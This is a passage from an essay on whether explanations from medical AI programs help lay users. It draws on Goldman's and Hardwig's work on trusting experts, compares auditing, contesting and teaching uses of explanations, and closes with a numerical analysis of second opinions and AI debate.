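Few readers are completely unable to judge an explanation. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) discusses how lay people can choose between experts who disagree. He distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess, from exoteric ones, whose truth she can. Most explanations contain both kinds. If a program recommends an antibiotic because the infection is probably bacterial and the patient has no allergy to penicillin, the patient can't judge the first reason, but she knows whether she is allergic.

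Suppose a program gives wrong advice to 100 of 1,000 patients, and 15 of those errors come from a wrong fact about the patient. If an explanation lists the facts the program used, patients have a chance to catch those 15 errors, but they have no way to recognise the other 85.

A reader can sometimes also tell whether the program was in a position to know. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Anyone who understood the colours could make a similar discovery from the Michigan heat maps that highlighted bones instead of lungs. But this kind of check can only give a reason for doubt. A speaker without a blindfold may still know nothing about cars, and a map that highlights the lungs does not show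 that the diagnosis is right.

Apart from this, the reader learns only that the program produced reasons and that they sound competent. That should raise her confidence in the advice only if the program's reasons tend to be less convincing when its advice is wrong.

### Other purposes

An explanation that can't help its reader find errors may still be useful for another purpose or to someone else. Each purpose needs its own test, because an explanation that serves one may not serve the others.

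| Purpose | Who benefits | How to find out whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a specialist, auditor or developer check the program | Later users and their patients | Plant known faults and see whether auditors find more of them with explanations |
| Giving grounds to contest a decision | The person the decision affects | Compare how many wrong and right decisions people overturn on appeal, with and without reasons |
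| Assigning responsibility | People who were harmed, and people who might wrongly take the blame | Give investigators incidents with known causes and see how often they find the cause |
| Teaching | The user, in later cases | Test users later, without the program |
| Reassurance | The user, or the program's seller | See whether confidence rises only when the advice is more likely to be right |

An explanation can let someone else check a model on the user's behalf. In one well-known case, a model trained on hospital records gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients, because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had improved their chances. A patient with asthma who sees her own low score will probably just be relieved, but a developer who sees that asthma lowers the score can ask a physician why.

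Auditors also have an advantage because they see many cases. If a fault affects one patient in 50, a physician who uses the program for ten patients has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who reads 200 explanations has a 98% chance and will find four examples on average, which may be enough to notice a pattern. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems and catch their flaws and biases.

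The auditor still has to know that the explanation is accurate. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that the method that produces an explanation can be as opaque as the model it describes. Suppose an explanation attributes a diagnosis of melanoma to the size, shape and colour of the mole. The user then has an appealing picture and believes, without grounds, that it shows how the model works. This is a serious objection to relying on one explanation for one patient. An auditor is better able to test the explanation, for example by changing the colour of the mole in 100 photographs and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

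An explanation can help people contest a decision even if they don't understand the model. If a lender tells an applicant that she was refused a loan because she missed a payment in March, she can produce the bank statement that shows she paid. But the explanation must give the actual reason. If a post-hoc method names the wrong factor, she will dispute something that didn't affect the decision.

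Patients also know their own values better than any physician does. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient and a clinician whose program recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may rest on assumptions about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth, and if the program is opaque, neither can find out. Véliz and colleagues think this may undermine patient autonomy and informed consent.

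This is the best reason I know of in this literature for explaining a recommendation to someone with no medical training, because the patient is the authority on how much pain she will accept. She needs to know what the program was designed to achieve and how it weighed survival against side effects. A saliency map or a list of laboratory values would not help her.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) makes a related distinction between an explanation, which describes why a reasoner reached a judgement, and a justification, which shows why the judgement is good. It criticises research on explainable AI for neglecting justification. A patient who contests a treatment mainly wants a justification, and the hospital may be able to give one without examining how the model works internally.

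**Assigning responsibility.** Véliz and colleagues suggest that transparency might protect against automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate a program's reliability, because a clinician who can retrace a recommendation is easier to hold accountable. This argument holds only if the clinician can judge what she retraces. If she can't, an explanation may make her look responsible for an error she had no way of noticing, which would benefit the developer.

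Investigators can use an explanation after an incident even if the clinician never saw it. They also need a record of the facts she entered, the version of the program and the advice it gave. If someone mistyped a laboratory result, that record will show the cause without an explanation of the model's reasoning.

Explanations can be used for teaching. A student who learns from a program's explanation that tetracycline stains growing teeth can apply that reason to the next child, even without the program. To find out whether she has learned it, a teacher has to test her later on new cases without the program.

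A student who can't check explanations will also learn from the wrong ones. If the program is wrong in one case out of five, one lesson in five may teach her a plausible argument for a mistake. A teacher can avoid this by choosing cases with known answers and having a specialist review the explanations in advance, but a physician with a new patient can't do that.

A frightened patient may reasonably want to hear that there are good reasons for her treatment, and telling her so is not deceptive if it is true. But a program that generates equally convincing explanations for right and wrong advice will reassure her just as much when it is wrong. Showing her such an explanation to calm her is manipulation, at least if the designer knows this and she doesn't. A useful test is whether she would still feel reassured if she knew how the program produces its reasons. Telling her that the program has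 been right for 93 of the last 100 patients like her passes this test, if it is true.

According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic and colleagues say post-hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. A company that sells the model benefits from that impression whether or not the patient does.

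### Relying on experts whose reasons one cannot assess

People relied on experts they could not check long before consultation programs existed. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a lay person can rationally believe an expert even if she has not done the research, could not do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. She needs good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons.

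Hardwig's main argument is that people can rationally believe things they don't have evidence for themselves. Otherwise, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, which he considers absurd. Scientists also rely on each other's evidence. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists collected data and other groups examined 300,000 events to find 47 of interest. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

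Hardwig thinks that people who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with cruder beliefs. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not make her own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. Giving a lay reader a written rationale comes close to inviting her to do this. Hardwig would say that she can raise an objection, but that only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one.

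Hardwig accepts that a lay person can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to lay people than to other experts, because other experts can test a biased colleague's arguments directly.

His view that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence is harder to apply to a neural network. For MYCIN's rules, that person was the specialist who had dictated them. For a network trained on a million images, nobody may know why it gave a particular patient a particular diagnosis. The people at the end of the chain have test results, which show how often the network is right.

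Many philosophers since Hardwig have disagreed with him and counted an expert's word as evidence for what the expert asserts. If they are right, a diagnosis from a program with a good record is evidence about the patient, even though nobody can trace the program's reasoning.

Goldman thinks lay people often have more evidence for judging experts than Hardwig allows. He lists five kinds that a novice can use to decide which of two experts to believe, and each has a counterpart for programs.

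| Goldman's evidence about an expert | Counterpart for a consultation program |
|---|---|
| Arguments for the expert's view and against the rival's | An explanation, or two programs arguing opposite sides |
| Agreement from other experts | Agreement from other programs or from physicians |
| Appraisals by people who know the field, including credentials | Audits and approval by regulators |
| Interests and biases | Who built, paid for and tested the program |
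| Past track record | Past advice compared with what later turned out to be true |

Interests are often the easiest of these for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A hospital that buys a program based on the developer's own tests should have the same worry about the developer's interests.

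Goldman suggests that a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that a novice can assess one because a statement that only experts can judge at first (an "esoteric" statement) can later become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, a patient who could not judge a diagnosis of melanoma can read the biopsy report a week later.

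*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical about how much novices can achieve. When experts disagree, novices can assess the issue themselves or assess how reliable the experts are. The paper considers the first approach extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them such an advantage, yet explanations for lay readers usually depend on it.

### The dispute over explanation in medicine

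If past results can justify trusting an expert, they might also justify trusting a program that gives no explanation. The philosopher Alex London makes this case for medicine, and Hatherley and colleagues set out his argument to answer it. Physicians prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. On this view, what matters to patients is that a treatment or program works. London calls it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler, less accurate models in every case.

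London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make diagnoses and predictions and underestimate statistical methods. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment fit this description, since they usually kept their wrong answers when the program was right.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a program's reliability can justify believing its results without transparency, a position they call computational reliabilism. But they don't think being justified in believing a result is enough to justify acting on it. A physician may have good reason to believe a program's diagnosis of cancer and still have to work out with the patient whether chemotherapy is desirable.

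Véliz and colleagues reply that a program's reliability can decay. In their example, a program learns that patients from near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers. When a scan is unclear, it rightly leans towards a serious diagnosis for people from that area. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep doing this, and patients may have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. The patients recover, so nobody notices the mistake. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment.

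An accurate explanation might also reveal the problem, if it showed that the postcode had raised the score and the physician knew that the factory had closed. That counts in favour of explanations, but it depends on the reader having the right local knowledge. Véliz and colleagues also question the comparison with aspirin, because aspirin always works the same way, whereas many programs change as they receive new data.

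A separate criticism concerns current methods of explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that these methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a physician is deciding about an individual patient. Their claim fits most of the experiments with clinicians, in which explanations did little to reduce the harm of wrong advice. Ghassemi and her colleagues do recommend explanations for audits.

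Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability, but they share many of the doubts about post-hoc methods. These methods only approximate what the model does, and they often leave out most of it. If a program rates a woman at high risk of breast cancer and highlights part of her scan, the highlighting gives a physician who disagrees little reason to reconsider. Hatherley and colleagues mainly defend the use of models that people can understand directly, and they give three arguments for it.

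They argue that accuracy is not always what clinicians most want from a program. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted the program only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine, and did not need it to be very accurate. These pathologists could check the areas themselves, so the argument does not apply to a user who cannot.

Another argument is that an accurate program may not improve patients' health, because that depends on how clinicians respond to it. People are more likely to reject advice from a program they find opaque, even when following it would give better results. This is a good reason to run trials that measure patients' outcomes instead of accuracy alone. The argument supports interpretability only if understanding the program makes clinicians follow its right advice more than its wrong advice.

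The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin considers the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for data with meaningful features, such as blood pressure or age. If she is right, hospitals can often have both, and London's objection to simpler models is much weaker. It would still be unclear whether clinicians use an interpretable model well. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

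Hatherley and colleagues also argue, more pragmatically, that even if clinicians' preference for interpretable models is a prejudice, designers may have reason to satisfy it so that clinicians adopt the programs and patients benefit. But if adoption is the only goal, a convincing fake explanation would work just as well. Their argument holds only if the explanations give clinicians real understanding and the program is better than the clinicians who adopt it.

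Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the recent uptake of certified AI tools has renewed the debate over explainable AI, and that some experts object to including explanation methods in guidelines and standards because they doubt that the methods are reliable. For a user who cannot check reasons, the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because neither offers much evidence that a post-hoc explanation will help such a user decide about a single patient.

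### Track records, stated limits and second opinions

A user who can't judge a program's reasons may be able to use other information about the program, such as its track record. Her own experience helps, but it accumulates slowly. If she has seen the program give correct advice 50 times with no errors, it could still be wrong about 6% of the time. A hospital that compares 5,000 of the program's recommendations with later test results can give her a far better estimate of its error rate, and can break it down by type of patient.

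A track record can be built case by case for a suspected melanoma or an unidentified infection, because a biopsy or a culture will settle the question. This works less well for sepsis doses, because nobody learns what would have happened to the same patient on a different dose. A track record for treatments has to come from a trial that compares groups of patients.

Developers can also state a program's limits, much as a drug label lists the conditions the drug is approved for. Suppose a program is right for 94% of 900 adults and 54% of 100 children, or 900 of 1,000 patients. If its label warns against using it for children, and physicians on their own are right about 75% of the children, the total rises to 921. To follow the warning, physicians need to know the patient's age but not how the program works. The label helps only with limits that somebody has already found, and one purpose of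 audits is to find them.

A confidence figure gives similar information about a single case. It is calibrated if the program is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise for every other figure. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people did about as well with the figure alone as with the figure and an explanation. The user can't verify the calibration herself, and figures that are accurate on average can be wrong for a particular group or become wrong over time, as in the factory example. Someone therefore has to keep comparing the figures with actual results.

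Goldman shows that a second opinion that agrees with the first adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. The same is true of followers who sometimes disagree with him, if they are just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right.

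Suppose a program is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a second program gives the same answer.

| Second program agrees when the first is right | Second program agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 86% |
| 80% | 20% | 94% |

The last row describes two programs that are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Two programs trained on the same hospital's records, or two language models that learned from much the same text, may share more of their errors, as in the upper rows. The same may be true of a program and a physician who has already seen its answer. A useful second opinion is more likely to come from someone who has examined the patient and has not seen the first opinion.

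### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

AI safety researchers have proposed a more elaborate kind of second opinion, called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge decides. The researchers hope the judge will recognise a flaw in an argument when the opponent points it out, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

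Suppose two systems argue before a lay judge about whether a rash in a photograph is a sign of Lyme disease. If they disagree about whether the rash forms a ring, the judge can look at the photograph, but if they disagree about how often Lyme disease occurs without a ring, she still cannot tell which system is right.

Goldman's account of debates between human experts covers both listeners who can check the arguments and listeners who cannot. In what he calls direct justification, the listener can judge the premises and whether they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she infers which expert knows more from the way they argue. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows the subject better.

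Goldman warns that speed and polish are much weaker signs of expertise, because a well-coached witness can have both. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who considers an expert's manner an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it. Language models can easily produce polished arguments for either side. Two copies of the same model may also share a gap in their knowledge, so that neither raises the point that would have settled the question.

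Even with an informative debate, a judge can do worse than by following the program. Suppose a program is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. One system defends the program's answer and another defends the opposite answer. In the eyes of a lay judge, the argument for the right answer holds up against the other side's objections 90% of the time, and the argument for the wrong answer does so 60% of the time.

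| Which argument survives | Cases where the program is right | Cases where the program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one for the program's answer | 288 | 12 |
| Only the one for the opposite answer | 48 | 72 |
| Both or neither | 464 | 116 |

A judge who relies only on the debate, and guesses when it is inconclusive, will be right in 288 + 72 + 290 = 650 cases. That is better than guessing every time but much worse than the 800 she would get by accepting every answer. If she also knows the program's record, she can accept its answer unless only the opposing argument survives, and she will then be right in 288 + 72 + 464 = 824 cases.

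A debate is useful to the user only if it helps her judge more accurately than she would with just the program's answer and track record, not merely more accurately than she would unaided. Its arguments must also be ones that a person with her knowledge can follow. Bansal and colleagues tested a much simpler way of presenting the other side, highlighting the words that supported the opposite answer, and it did not make people more accurate.
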